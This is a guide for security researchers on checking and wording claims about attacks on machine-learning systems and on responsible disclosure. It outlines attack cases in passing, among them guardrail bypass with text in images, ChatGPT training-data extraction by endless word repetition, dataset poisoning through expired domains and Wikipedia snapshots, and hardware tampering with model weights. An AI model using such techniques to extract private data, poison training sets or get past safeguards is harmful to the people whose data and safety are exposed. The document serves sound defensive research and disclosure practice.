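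The distinction between getting past a guardrail and defeating the whole system matters to attackers too. On Qwen3-VL, neither of two text-reading guardrails blocked any of the requests in pictures, yet only 4% of the attacks succeeded, because the model itself refused most of them. On Pixtral, which usually answers such requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-reading guardrail. For both models, an abstract could truthfully claim that the attack gets past the guardrail, but the attack often defeats the whole system only on Pixtral.

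### What to do before announcing a break

An attacker should begin by reproducing the defence's published numbers with the settings its designers prescribe. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported that a defence called Stochastic Activation Pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a model, gave no protection. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that the attackers had rebuilt the defence incorrectly, forgetting to average its answers over several runs. They reached the published accuracy only by doubling one of its settings, which should have warned them of a mistake. The original attack failed on most images against the correct version, so it did not support the 2018 conclusion, but a new attack cut accuracy to 0.1% and confirmed it.

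Researchers who rebuild many methods need to check all of them against the originals. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) describes a line-by-line audit before submission that found discrepancies in four attacks and two defences. The team corrected them and reran every affected experiment. The conclusions held, but one claimed benefit was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

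The attack must then stay within the bounds of the claim it is testing. The first report on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence put its robust accuracy near zero. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the permitted change from the previous round's result instead of the original image (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). The total change could therefore reach 160 steps out of 255 instead of the permitted 8. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, corrected their figures and dropped the words "is not robust" from their report's title. They now recommend saving the hostile images to disk and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

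Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test of a stronger model and calls the defence's robustness non-trivial, while Zhang and colleagues call it overclaimed. Both can be right, since 14% is more accuracy than an undefended model would usually keep under attack, but far less than 48%. Fort also showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and most people chose the same "wrong" label as the model. If a permitted change turns an image of a house into an image of a road, the model is not mistaken when it answers "road". Two images are too few to show how often this happens, but they are a reason to look at the successful attacks as well as count them.

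The defence's designers know the code and have a strong motive to find errors in the attack, so it makes sense to send them the draft before publication, with the attack code and a date for their reply. Dhillon, who designed the pruning defence, wrote the erratum with Carlini, and both say the error was found because each side had released its code.

The published paper should report the designers' answer, including any part the attackers reject, or state that they gave none. It should also identify the version attacked and state whether the attackers tested a repair. It can simply state, "The authors have proposed a fix, which we have not tested." For a privacy method such as InstaHide, which mixes private images together before people share them, even a successful repair protects only images not yet released.

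## Wording titles, abstracts and press statements

Once the designers have replied and the figures are final, the authors still have to summarize the result in a title. The title will reach many more people than the paper, through search results, reference lists and news stories. Authors should therefore treat it as a claim and hold it to the same standard as any other sentence in the paper.

### What a title commits its authors to

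*NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) states its conclusion bluntly in the title, without qualification. NeuraCrypt encodes sensitive images, such as X-rays, using a neural network with secret random weights, so that the owner can share the encoded versions for training without sharing the originals.

The title is fair because Carlini and colleagues refuted the designers' privacy claim by the designers' own standards. The designers had published a challenge in which an attacker receives a set of chest X-rays and their encodings in shuffled order and has to pair them up. The attacker should expect to get one pair right if the scheme is secure. The team got all 14,643 right, and also showed that NeuraCrypt did not meet the formal definitions of privacy in its designers' paper.

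Carlini and colleagues also limited their title to one method. A broader title, such as "Encoded images are not private", would have claimed more than the evidence supported. Earlier work had found general barriers to private training on encoded data, but, as they note, it did not cover encodings that use a secret key.

A reader can still infer too much from the four words. In the challenge, the attacker already has the original X-rays, so a perfect score does not show that a stranger could look at an encoded X-ray and see the patient's lungs. The abstract describes the designers' promise as protection against somebody with "access only to the encoded dataset" but does not mention that the challenge gives the attacker more than that.

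*When the Curious Abandon Honesty: Federated Learning Is Not Private* (Boenisch et al.) makes a claim about federated learning in general, but the attack it describes needs a malicious server that alters the model it sends out. The title mentions this condition only through a pun on "honest but curious" servers, which specialists will understand and a hospital manager probably won't. Anyone who shortens the title to its second half drops the condition. If the title means that federated learning does not guarantee privacy on its own, one successful attack is enough to prove it, and "Federated Learning Alone Does Not Guarantee Privacy" would have been exact.

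Hatamizadeh and colleagues titled their paper *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* A question suits their mixed result, in which one of nine simulated participants measurably leaked data. But someone who reads only the title is left with a suspicion and no answer, and the suspicion alone may be enough to stop a project. A team with a definite answer should state it in the title.

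In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, "part" and "production" are both accurate, but neither specifies what the team took. "Extracting the Last Layer of Two OpenAI Language Models" would be more exact, though it would omit the sizes the team measured on other models.

Authors can also use the title to describe what they did and leave the verdict to the abstract. The team that attacked the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had to drop "is not robust" from its title after Fort's corrections, and ended up with *Evaluating the Robustness of*. That was a sensible choice after a correction, because the new wording would be true whatever the figures turned out to be. But it understates the result, since somebody choosing a defence would not learn from the title that most of the reported robustness disappeared under the team's attacks. "Less Robust Than Reported" would have fitted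 both the original and the corrected findings.

### Revising an abstract

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist with their papers. In the item on claims, they state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the accompanying guidance, claims should match the results and reflect how far the results are likely to generalise. The item does not cover the title, even though a mismatch there will reach the most people.

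Suppose that the group that attacked SynthWard had submitted this abstract:

> We show that synthetic data is not private, though hospitals share it because they believe it is. Our practical attack can identify any patient in the training data and succeeds under real-world conditions. All hospitals that share synthetic records are putting their patients at risk.

The first problem is the word "private". Some readers will take it to mean that nobody can read a diagnosis, others that nobody can find a name, and others that nobody can tell who took part. The group tested only the last of these, membership, so the abstract should name that property. It should also name SynthWard 2.1, because the group did not test synthetic data in general.

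"Can identify any patient" contains three errors. "Identify" is wrong because the attacker already knew who the patient was. "Any" implies that the attack works on whichever patient the attacker picks, but the test found 9% of members. "Can" is fine in a sentence about a single success, since one success proves that a thing is possible, but next to "any" it makes a 9% success rate sound like 100%. The simplest fix is a past-tense verb followed by a number, such as "flagged 9% of members".

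Even careful authors can claim more than they tested. Carlini and colleagues write that they solved NeuraCrypt completely "regardless of the size of the security parameter", which is the number of layers applied to each piece of an image. They had tried only sizes 2, 7 and 15. There is no evidence that another size would have stopped them, but "at all three sizes we tried" would have matched what they tested.

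When authors call an attack "practical", they are giving an opinion about the attacker's circumstances. An attack that requires a patient's full record may be practical for an insurer, which may well hold that record, but not for a curious neighbour, who does not. Readers can judge this if the abstract states what the attacker needs and how long the attack takes (for example, an hour on a laptop).

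"Real-world" should mean that the group attacked a system somebody else was using, with its safeguards running, but this group trained its own copy. The last sentence, about "all hospitals", does not follow from tests of one program, and it contradicts the group's finding that the attack failed with 50,000 records. A revised abstract could read as follows.

> SynthWard 2.1 generates artificial patient records from real ones. We tested whether an attacker who already holds a patient's full record can tell, from the artificial records alone, whether that patient's record was in the program's training data. We trained our own copy on 1,000 records with the differential-privacy option off. The attack took an hour on a laptop and flagged 9% of the patients in the training data and 1% of other patients. On a copy trained on 50,000 records, it did no better than guessing. We did not test sizes in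 between, or the program with the option on.

The revision is about 100 words, twice as long as the original but still short for an abstract. A matching title would be "SynthWard 2.1 Can Reveal Who Was in a Small Training Set". "Can" is the right word in this title.

Published abstracts usually make milder errors. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) presents a way to fool image classifiers by altering the patterns of coarse and fine detail in a picture. Its abstract calls the attacks "highly effective, even across different, unseen architectures" but gives no success rate. The abstract also omits what access the attacker needs. The threat model, in the body of the paper, gives the attacker the model, its gradients, the input images and the loss function (the measure of error). The tests on unseen models used images that had been altered using a different model,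 so the attacker still needs full access to some classifier, though not to the target.

Specialists will assume most of this, and the paper's main contribution is a mathematical method, not a break of any product. But the abstract also recommends such attacks for evaluating "safety-critical and security-sensitive applications", and an outsider could easily conclude that the team had attacked one, although the paper's examples come from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Adding "with full access to one image classifier" and a success rate would have prevented the misunderstanding. The abstract's closing sentence is better judged because it says only that the method "could serve as a theoretical baseline".

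### A headline about "Anthropic tech"

A paper's wording limits what its authors can be blamed for, but not what happens to the claim afterwards. Matthews (2026) reported on work by the cybersecurity firm Alt Security in the Newsweek article *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. The article appeared on 25 November, six days after Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went public.

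Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside systems, in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation in December 2025. Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in other organisations' programs that use the protocol. One was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the researchers got past some authentication checks in a test account. Three were in a tool for working with code repositories, and another was in Ruflo, an open-source platform. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, told Newsweek that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP and not from the protocol itself.

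Matthews's opening sentence carefully places the flaws in software built on technology that Anthropic pioneered, and a few paragraphs later Matthews states plainly that the researchers did not report a breach of the company's systems. Anthropic did create the protocol, which gives the headline some support, but it no longer ran the standard by the time of the article, and a bug in one company's mail program is not a flaw in email. A reader who saw only the headline would expect a fix from Anthropic, when it was the people running AWS's server who needed to upgrade it.

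### A headline about hacked hardware

A month earlier, CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The research came from Eclypsium, which sells protection for hardware and firmware, the low-level software that runs a machine's components. In one demonstration, its researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

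According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish version of the story, the attacker first needs access to one of two server components: a data processing unit, which can read and change the machine's memory, or the controller that staff use to manage the machine remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a passage from Eclypsium's report that makes the same point in general terms. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), and a trade-press article, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), each describe the conditions in different words.

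| Source | Wording | What the attacker seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium's report, quoted by International Business Times | "A sufficiently privileged component can alter that state" | Control of a component with high privileges |
| Announcement by Eclypsium | A compromise of infrastructure "could affect a model and its reasoning" | A successful break-in beforehand |
| Summary line in Geller | "Compromising any one component could let adversaries change model weights" | Control of any component at all |
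| Headline of Lyngaas | "AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers" | Nothing in particular |

The report's "sufficiently privileged component" became "any one component" in a single step, and the CNN headline omits the condition. The headline is still literally true, since Eclypsium did what it describes on an Nvidia computing platform, and two independent hardware experts whom CNN consulted found the results credible. But most readers will picture a hacker attacking a chatbot from outside, not one who has already taken over part of the server. A headline of about the same length could have kept the condition: "Hackers who control a server's hardware can secretly change a chatbot's answers".

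Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, but its spokesperson played down the danger. According to a Taiwanese report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the spokesperson said that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. Eclypsium says such protections depend on how customers configure and use them. Both can be right, and the size of the threat depends on how many data centres run with the protections off. Both companies also sell security products that the story helps to advertise.

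A summary that says an attack requires a particular setting should also say whether that setting is the default, if this is known. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) opens with an attack that gives "complete control of NVIDIA CPUs". Rowhammer attacks corrupt memory by accessing neighbouring rows of it very rapidly. The rest of the post explains that two teams attacked two models of Nvidia graphics card and, through them, took control of the host computer's memory, so the opening line is wrong about the target. The attack also requires a memory protection called IOMMU to be off, which is the default. Mentioning the requirement without the default would understate the attack by making the requirement sound like a serious limitation.

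Researchers seldom write the headlines, but they often write the statement from which reporters work. A useful one begins with who should do what, and includes a sentence about what did not happen that a reporter can copy. The SynthWard group might send out the following:

> Hospitals that trained SynthWard 2.1 on about 1,000 records with the differential-privacy option off should stop sharing its output until they have spoken to the maker. Someone who already has a patient's file may be able to tell whether that patient was in the training data. We attacked our own copy of the program. We did not obtain any hospital's records or test other programs.

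### Whether strong titles get vulnerabilities fixed

Schneier's 2007 essay on full disclosure lends some support to the argument, made by researchers who favour dramatic titles, that attention gets vulnerabilities fixed. But Schneier was defending the publication of details, which researchers can publish just as well under an exact title as under an exaggerated one.

The Newsweek story may not show that publicity gets vulnerabilities fixed. Alt Security told Matthews that fixes were out for the five vulnerabilities it had publicly identified, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still waiting. But under coordinated disclosure, the vulnerabilities that researchers have made public will mostly be fixed ones, whether or not publicity has any effect. AWS published its security bulletin, which thanked the researcher who had reported the flaw, on 27 October, four weeks before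 the headline. Google and OpenAI likewise changed their interfaces before Carlini's team published its extraction attack.

The prospect of publication may have hurried all three vendors, and a handful of cases can't rule that out. Measuring the effect of a title would require comparing similar vulnerabilities announced in different words. Still, vendors that fear publication do so from the day they receive the report, when the paper may not have a title yet.

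Attention matters more when the fix depends on users. NeuraCrypt's users needed to know that they should stop relying on it, and a flat negative in the title was a good way to tell them. AWS's customers needed to know that they should upgrade, and a headline with "AWS" in it would have reached more of them than one with "Anthropic". Hen told Newsweek that businesses receive so many warnings about vulnerabilities that they "can't fix it all". If a security team in that position spends a morning looking for a patch from Anthropic, it has less time to install the one from AWS.

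## Deciding whether to delay publication

A vendor that receives a vulnerability report usually asks the researchers to delay publication. Whether they should agree depends mostly on what the vendor can do in that time. In *Why I attack*, Carlini proposes that the more patchable a vulnerability is, the stronger the case for letting the system's owners fix it before the researchers publish. If nobody can fix it, waiting protects no one, and people who haven't heard about the vulnerability continue to expose themselves to it.

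Carlini once kept quiet about bugs he had found for four years, which seems to break the rule. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could change any student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. The bugs were of a common kind, but the system was very old and its builders had left, so he knew a fix would take a long time. Going public early is worthwhile if it leads to a fix or lets people avoid the system, and here it would have done neither. Students had no other way to enrol and no other university was likely to adopt the software, so publication would have helped only attackers.

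### A comparison of harms

The rule can be turned into a rough calculation. Let n be the number of people newly exposed each day who would have stayed away if warned, and d the number of days of delay. Let U be the number of current users, and p the chance that somebody uses the publication to attack them before a fix. Delay is the better choice if

n × d < U × p.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a fault that lets one customer read another's conversations. The pharmacy has 200,000 customers, 300 more join each day, and the vendor needs 30 days to fix the fault. The researchers estimate a 20% chance of an attack if they publish now. Waiting exposes 300 × 30 = 9,000 new customers, while publishing now gives an expected 200,000 × 0.2 = 40,000 victims, so they should wait. Their estimate doesn't need to be exact, because waiting is better as long as the chance of an attack is above 4.5%.

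Suppose hospitals encode patients' records with a broken method before releasing them. They have already released 2,000 records and release another 100 each day. Delaying publication by 90 days would expose another 9,000 people. Publishing immediately can harm at most the 2,000 whose records are already out, even if an attack is certain, so the researchers should publish immediately.

The comparison overstates the harm of delay because it counts everyone newly exposed as a victim. A repair would protect the pharmacy's 9,000 new customers as well as its existing ones, so the new customers would be harmed only if someone attacks during the 30 days. No repair can protect the hospitals' patients, and delay only postpones the danger to the first 2,000.

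*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities in ordinary software within a day of disclosure. This shows how fast attackers can move, but it doesn't mean p is 50%, because the figure leaves out vulnerabilities that were not widely exploited.

### Ninety days' notice for ChatGPT

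On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt made it repeat the word "poem". When told to repeat a word forever, the model eventually stopped and produced ordinary internet text, some of it copied from its training data. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers understood this only on 31 July, when they found long passages of the output in a public collection of training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in queries. One response contained a real email address and phone number.

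The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The comparison of harms supports the delay if the people at risk are taken to be those whose details were in the training data, not ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had already trained the model, so waiting put few or no additional people at risk, while publishing immediately would have let anyone with $200 repeat the attack. OpenAI could also use the time to block the attack by changing its interface.

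The delay did have a disadvantage for people outside OpenAI. The paper warns developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards, and a company that trained a model on private records that autumn would not have seen this warning. For this reason, Carlini normally publishes training-data extraction attacks as soon as he finds them, and he describes the ChatGPT attack as the one exception.

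The team also kept the attack secret for longer than the 90 days. It told OpenAI 30 days after understanding the attack, so d was 120. In early August, several other people independently found the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it, but like the team at first, they did not realise that the text was training data. If one of them had checked, the attack would have become public before OpenAI received the draft.

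The vulnerability could be only partly patched. The blog post distinguishes an exploit (a particular way of attacking) from the vulnerability it uses. OpenAI could filter out requests for endless repetition, but the model would still contain the memorised text, and a different prompt might extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes two attacks, one more than the first version. In such cases, it makes sense to delay publication until the vendor has had time to block the known exploit, because waiting until nobody can extract any training data could take years.

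### Poisoned datasets and new classes of bug

Attackers can poison image models by buying expired web domains, because many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Earlier researchers had found that 0.01% was enough for some attacks, but they assumed the attacker could also change the captions.

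The fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that the download program can reject any picture that has changed. The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and wrote the necessary patches for the most popular download program. Carlini recalls in his essay that the owners rolled out a fix before publication, but according to the paper, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks. The remaining maintainers may have hesitated because the checks also reject pictures that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

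Delay did little harm here because the team knew of no real attack of this kind, and anyone who had already downloaded the pictures was safe from a domain that changed hands later. Publication endangered only those who would download a dataset between the announcement and the fix, so they are the people to count as U.

Publishing a fault after the vendor has fixed it is useful when others can learn from it. In the early 2010s, Carlini reported about a hundred faults in web applications but published almost none of them, because there was nothing for others to learn from them. But when he and a colleague found that more than half of the Chrome browser extensions they had studied were open to attack, they told the developers, waited for the fixes and then published. Other developers were making the same kinds of mistake, and fixing the extensions in the study would not have stopped them.

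In the comparison of harms, repairing a system brings U × p close to zero for that system, but n stays above zero for every system whose builders don't know about the problem. For example, anyone who compiles a new list of web addresses without hashes creates a dataset that an attacker can poison.

Publication also helps people recognise related weaknesses that need a different repair. Developers train models on official Wikipedia snapshots, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could therefore change an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot would keep the false version even though editors usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes. To prevent this, Wikipedia could randomise the order or hold back recent edits. A maintainer who had received only the patch for expired domains would have had no reason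 to look for this problem.

Publishing a class of bug helps attackers find unpatched systems. Researchers can reduce that risk by also warning the owners of similar systems, as Carlini's group did before publishing its partial extraction of OpenAI's models.

### When others find the same vulnerability

Keeping quiet protects users only if nobody else finds or leaks the vulnerability, so the p in the comparison should be the extra risk that publication creates. Suppose there is already a 16% chance that someone else will discover and exploit the pharmacy's fault during the 30 days. Waiting then lowers the risk to current customers by only four percentage points, from 20% to 16%, and protects 8,000 people instead of 40,000. That is fewer than the 9,000 newly exposed, so the strict comparison now favours publishing. But only 16% of those 9,000, or 1,440, would be expected to come to harm. If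 the researchers count only those 1,440, waiting is still better.

Language models have made it much easier for different people to find the same software bug. Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) started a debate among open-source developers by describing a flood of reports from people who used language models to search for vulnerabilities. In a reply under the same title, Lang wrote that Red Hat, a software company, was receiving reports of the same fault from independent groups while the fault was still under embargo (the agreed period of secrecy). Another reply (2026) pointed out that keeping a fault secret takes work, and maintainers waste that effort if an attacker with the same tool finds the fault in the meantime.

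Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, proposed making public every security bug found by AI. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied with a reservation that this would help the project's security team a lot. Tarreau's new guidance for Linux, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, is that AI-assisted reports should "be treated as public".

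This evidence comes from ordinary software, where a tool can search the code for known kinds of mistake. It shows that honest researchers find the same bugs, but it doesn't show how often attackers find them. An attack on a privacy method may need a new idea, in which case it could stay secret longer. But researchers who found their attack by asking a widely available model to look for one should assume others have it too.

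Details withheld during a delay can also leak. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, released fixes for two faults that let attackers run their own code on a server. Willison (2026) reported that exploits had been circulating since the night before because of a leak in the coordinated disclosure process.

Carlini applies his rule to a broken cipher and advises the finder to go public quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) faced a similar decision when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They announced the findings on 5 December 2026 but did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

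Carlini's advice fits messages that somebody has already intercepted. But people will keep using the old cryptography until they have replaced it, and a published method could expose them in the meantime. The companies expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. In the comparison of harms, U is enormous and a fix is months away, which favours withholding the method. But every day without a warning adds messages that an attacker could store and read later, which favours announcing the weakness early, as the two companies did. Without the dates, nobody outside the companies can judge whether they announced it early enough. And if two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third group may do so before the replacement is complete.

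### Notice periods and where they conflict

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If they do, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it (Schneier 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Nasr and colleagues followed the same 90-day custom with OpenAI.

Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice for research on language-processing systems and ask authors to report in the paper that they gave it. None of the 80 peer-reviewed security papers they examined from that field reported giving notice. Some researchers may have warned a vendor without reporting it, and many of the papers attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention notice either.

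Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published by the nonprofit evaluator in August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws. After telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing. It will extend this period only by mutual agreement, and only if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the vulnerability. For behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter or manipulate users, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

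These definitions incorporate Carlini's rule by counting a problem as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific and feasible technical fix. Researchers therefore don't automatically have to give the developer 60 days before publishing a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

Under the NeurIPS conference's *Code of Ethics*, authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's 2027 call for papers requires authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for replying to reviewers.

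| Source | Notice to the vendor | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier, on Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 if a fix arrives in time | |
| Lent and colleagues | 60 to 90 days | Best-effort notice for open-weight models |
| Transluce | Up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behavioural flaws | Longer by agreement; possibly none for developers that retaliate or offer researchers no legal protection |
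| NeurIPS | As the owner's procedure requires | None stated |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | By the deadline for replying to reviewers | Later only in exceptional cases, if the chairs agree |

Suppose a vendor's procedure forbids publication until the vendor has released a fix, and after 90 days there is still no fix. Transluce would have been free to publish a month earlier, and researchers following Lent and colleagues could publish now, but authors who took the NeurIPS rule literally would have to keep waiting, which would give the vendor a veto over the paper. A more sensible reading is that authors should report the problem in the way the owner asks and allow a reasonable time, but NeurIPS does not say this explicitly.

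Transluce may give no notice to a vendor with a record of threatening researchers, because the vendor could respond with a lawyer's letter instead of a fix. But the symposium's rule has no exemption for such vendors, and reviewers can reject a paper for failing to disclose. A team that wants to withhold notice needs to ask the chairs before it submits.

Conference timetables can also conflict with the patchability rule. USENIX, which runs another leading security conference, lets researchers request an embargo on an accepted paper until its 2027 symposium opens on 11 August. A first-round paper, whose final version is due on 14 January, could then be withheld for nearly seven months after that deadline. This may suit a team whose vendor needs time to prepare a patch. A team that has broken a method for encoding patient records should not request an embargo. It can post its paper online instead,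 which USENIX allows even during review.

### Partial fixes, open weights and reluctant vendors

Researchers can easily misjudge how hard a vulnerability is to patch, because they don't see the vendor's code or know what it would cost to change. Lent and colleagues point out that some faults in a model can't be removed without retraining it, which may be too expensive. But a vendor may have a remedy that outsiders did not think of, such as a filter in front of the model. Researchers can ask the vendor early what it would change, how long that would take and who would still be exposed afterwards. If the answer is vague, they can recalculate with a higher and a lower value of p. In the pharmacy example, halving p to 10% would not change the decision. If it did, a short delay with a fixed end date would limit the harm from a wrong guess.

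Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to patch because the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the old one. Willis (2025) of Project Zero describes a similar gap in ordinary software. After a supplier repairs a component, users remain exposed until the companies that build on it pass on the repair and the users install it. For a model, those companies would be the ones whose products run on its weights. Delaying publication can still give the developer time to prepare a corrected version or advice for users, but a 90-day delay will not protect people who never update.

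Carlini and Transluce could reach opposite decisions about vulnerabilities in open-weight models. Carlini treats an unpatchable vulnerability as a reason to publish at once, while Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially if nobody can feasibly patch the model. Their positions are closer when one considers who could act on the news. Companies that hear that a model leaks its training data can stop training on private records. But if a prompt makes a model give instructions for a chemical weapon, potential victims can't protect themselves by avoiding the model, and publishing the prompt helps only someone who wants the weapon. Carlini allows for such cases by noting that patchability is not the only consideration.

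Vendors may ask for more time only because the result is embarrassing, which can look much the same from outside as a difficult repair. It helps if researchers set the publication date in their first message and extend it only for a specific reason, such as a failed test or a scheduled release. Researchers may also want to publish before a rival does, so they should be equally ready to explain why they can't wait.

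Google's Project Zero is testing a way to pressure vendors without helping attackers much. Since July 2025, it has announced within about a week of each report which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the 90-day deadline expires, but not what the vulnerability is. Its *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports in November 2026, including several to Apple with deadlines in January. Schneier had mixed feelings about the policy. Attackers can learn from the notice which product to examine, though this would add little for a popular chatbot, and customers can see how long a vendor has known about a problem. But a hospital can't tell from the notice whether to stop using the product, so it is a poor substitute for publication when the vulnerability can't be patched.

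## Finding whom to notify

The researchers must find somebody to notify before a notice period can begin. In the case of the pharmacy's chatbot, they could write to the pharmacy, to the software company that built the assistant, or to the laboratory that trained the model inside it. If the conversations leak because of how the assistant stores them, the laboratory can't fix the leak, but an outsider usually can't see where the fault is.

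Many AI applications run on a model that another company controls. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that application vendors either forward reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they depend on. Until vendors do so, researchers can ask the application's vendor who supplies the affected component. If the attack also works on the model alone, researchers should warn the model's provider directly.

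Researchers who find a weakness in a dataset can notify its maintainers, but a weakness in a method may have no one responsible for it. CERT/CC published a note warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) compare this with a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, which a standards body maintains. Gradient descent has no such body, and no list shows which products use it. Researchers can instead contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose form accepts reports about any vendor's system.

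### One report for several recipients

Researchers who had found flaws affecting several AI developers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. Reporting such a flaw often meant filling in several forms, each with different requirements. The team compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, it also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe.

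Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make the issue public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Recipients wanted detail, but reporters wanted short forms. Recipients also stressed that they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect this.

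FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which fields appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

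FLARE-AI suggests recipients for a report based on the affected system and the type of flaw. The reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each one selected by email or through a direct connection. The reporter can also download the finished report as a machine-readable file without leaving a copy on the server.

Several of the organisations that helped design FLARE-AI have agreed to connect to it. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems the researchers had using them. But the team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

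A report can follow a standard format and still be inaccurate. The paper's sample report, included to illustrate the file format, describes the extraction of matrices from OpenAI's models ada and babbage but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. A security team that received it would start by looking at the wrong model. The sample also classifies the flaw as one that has caused real-world harm, although it describes only a research attack.

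### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies from product lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel for 96 (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Model providers did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms. The whole market is probably worse, since a preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested they lag behind.

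Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some common types. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Type | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
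| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors seem more willing to accept a report about a broken security property than one about a bad answer. If a prompt injection makes the pharmacy's assistant leak conversations, the report should therefore begin with "one customer can read another's messages" and then explain the technique.

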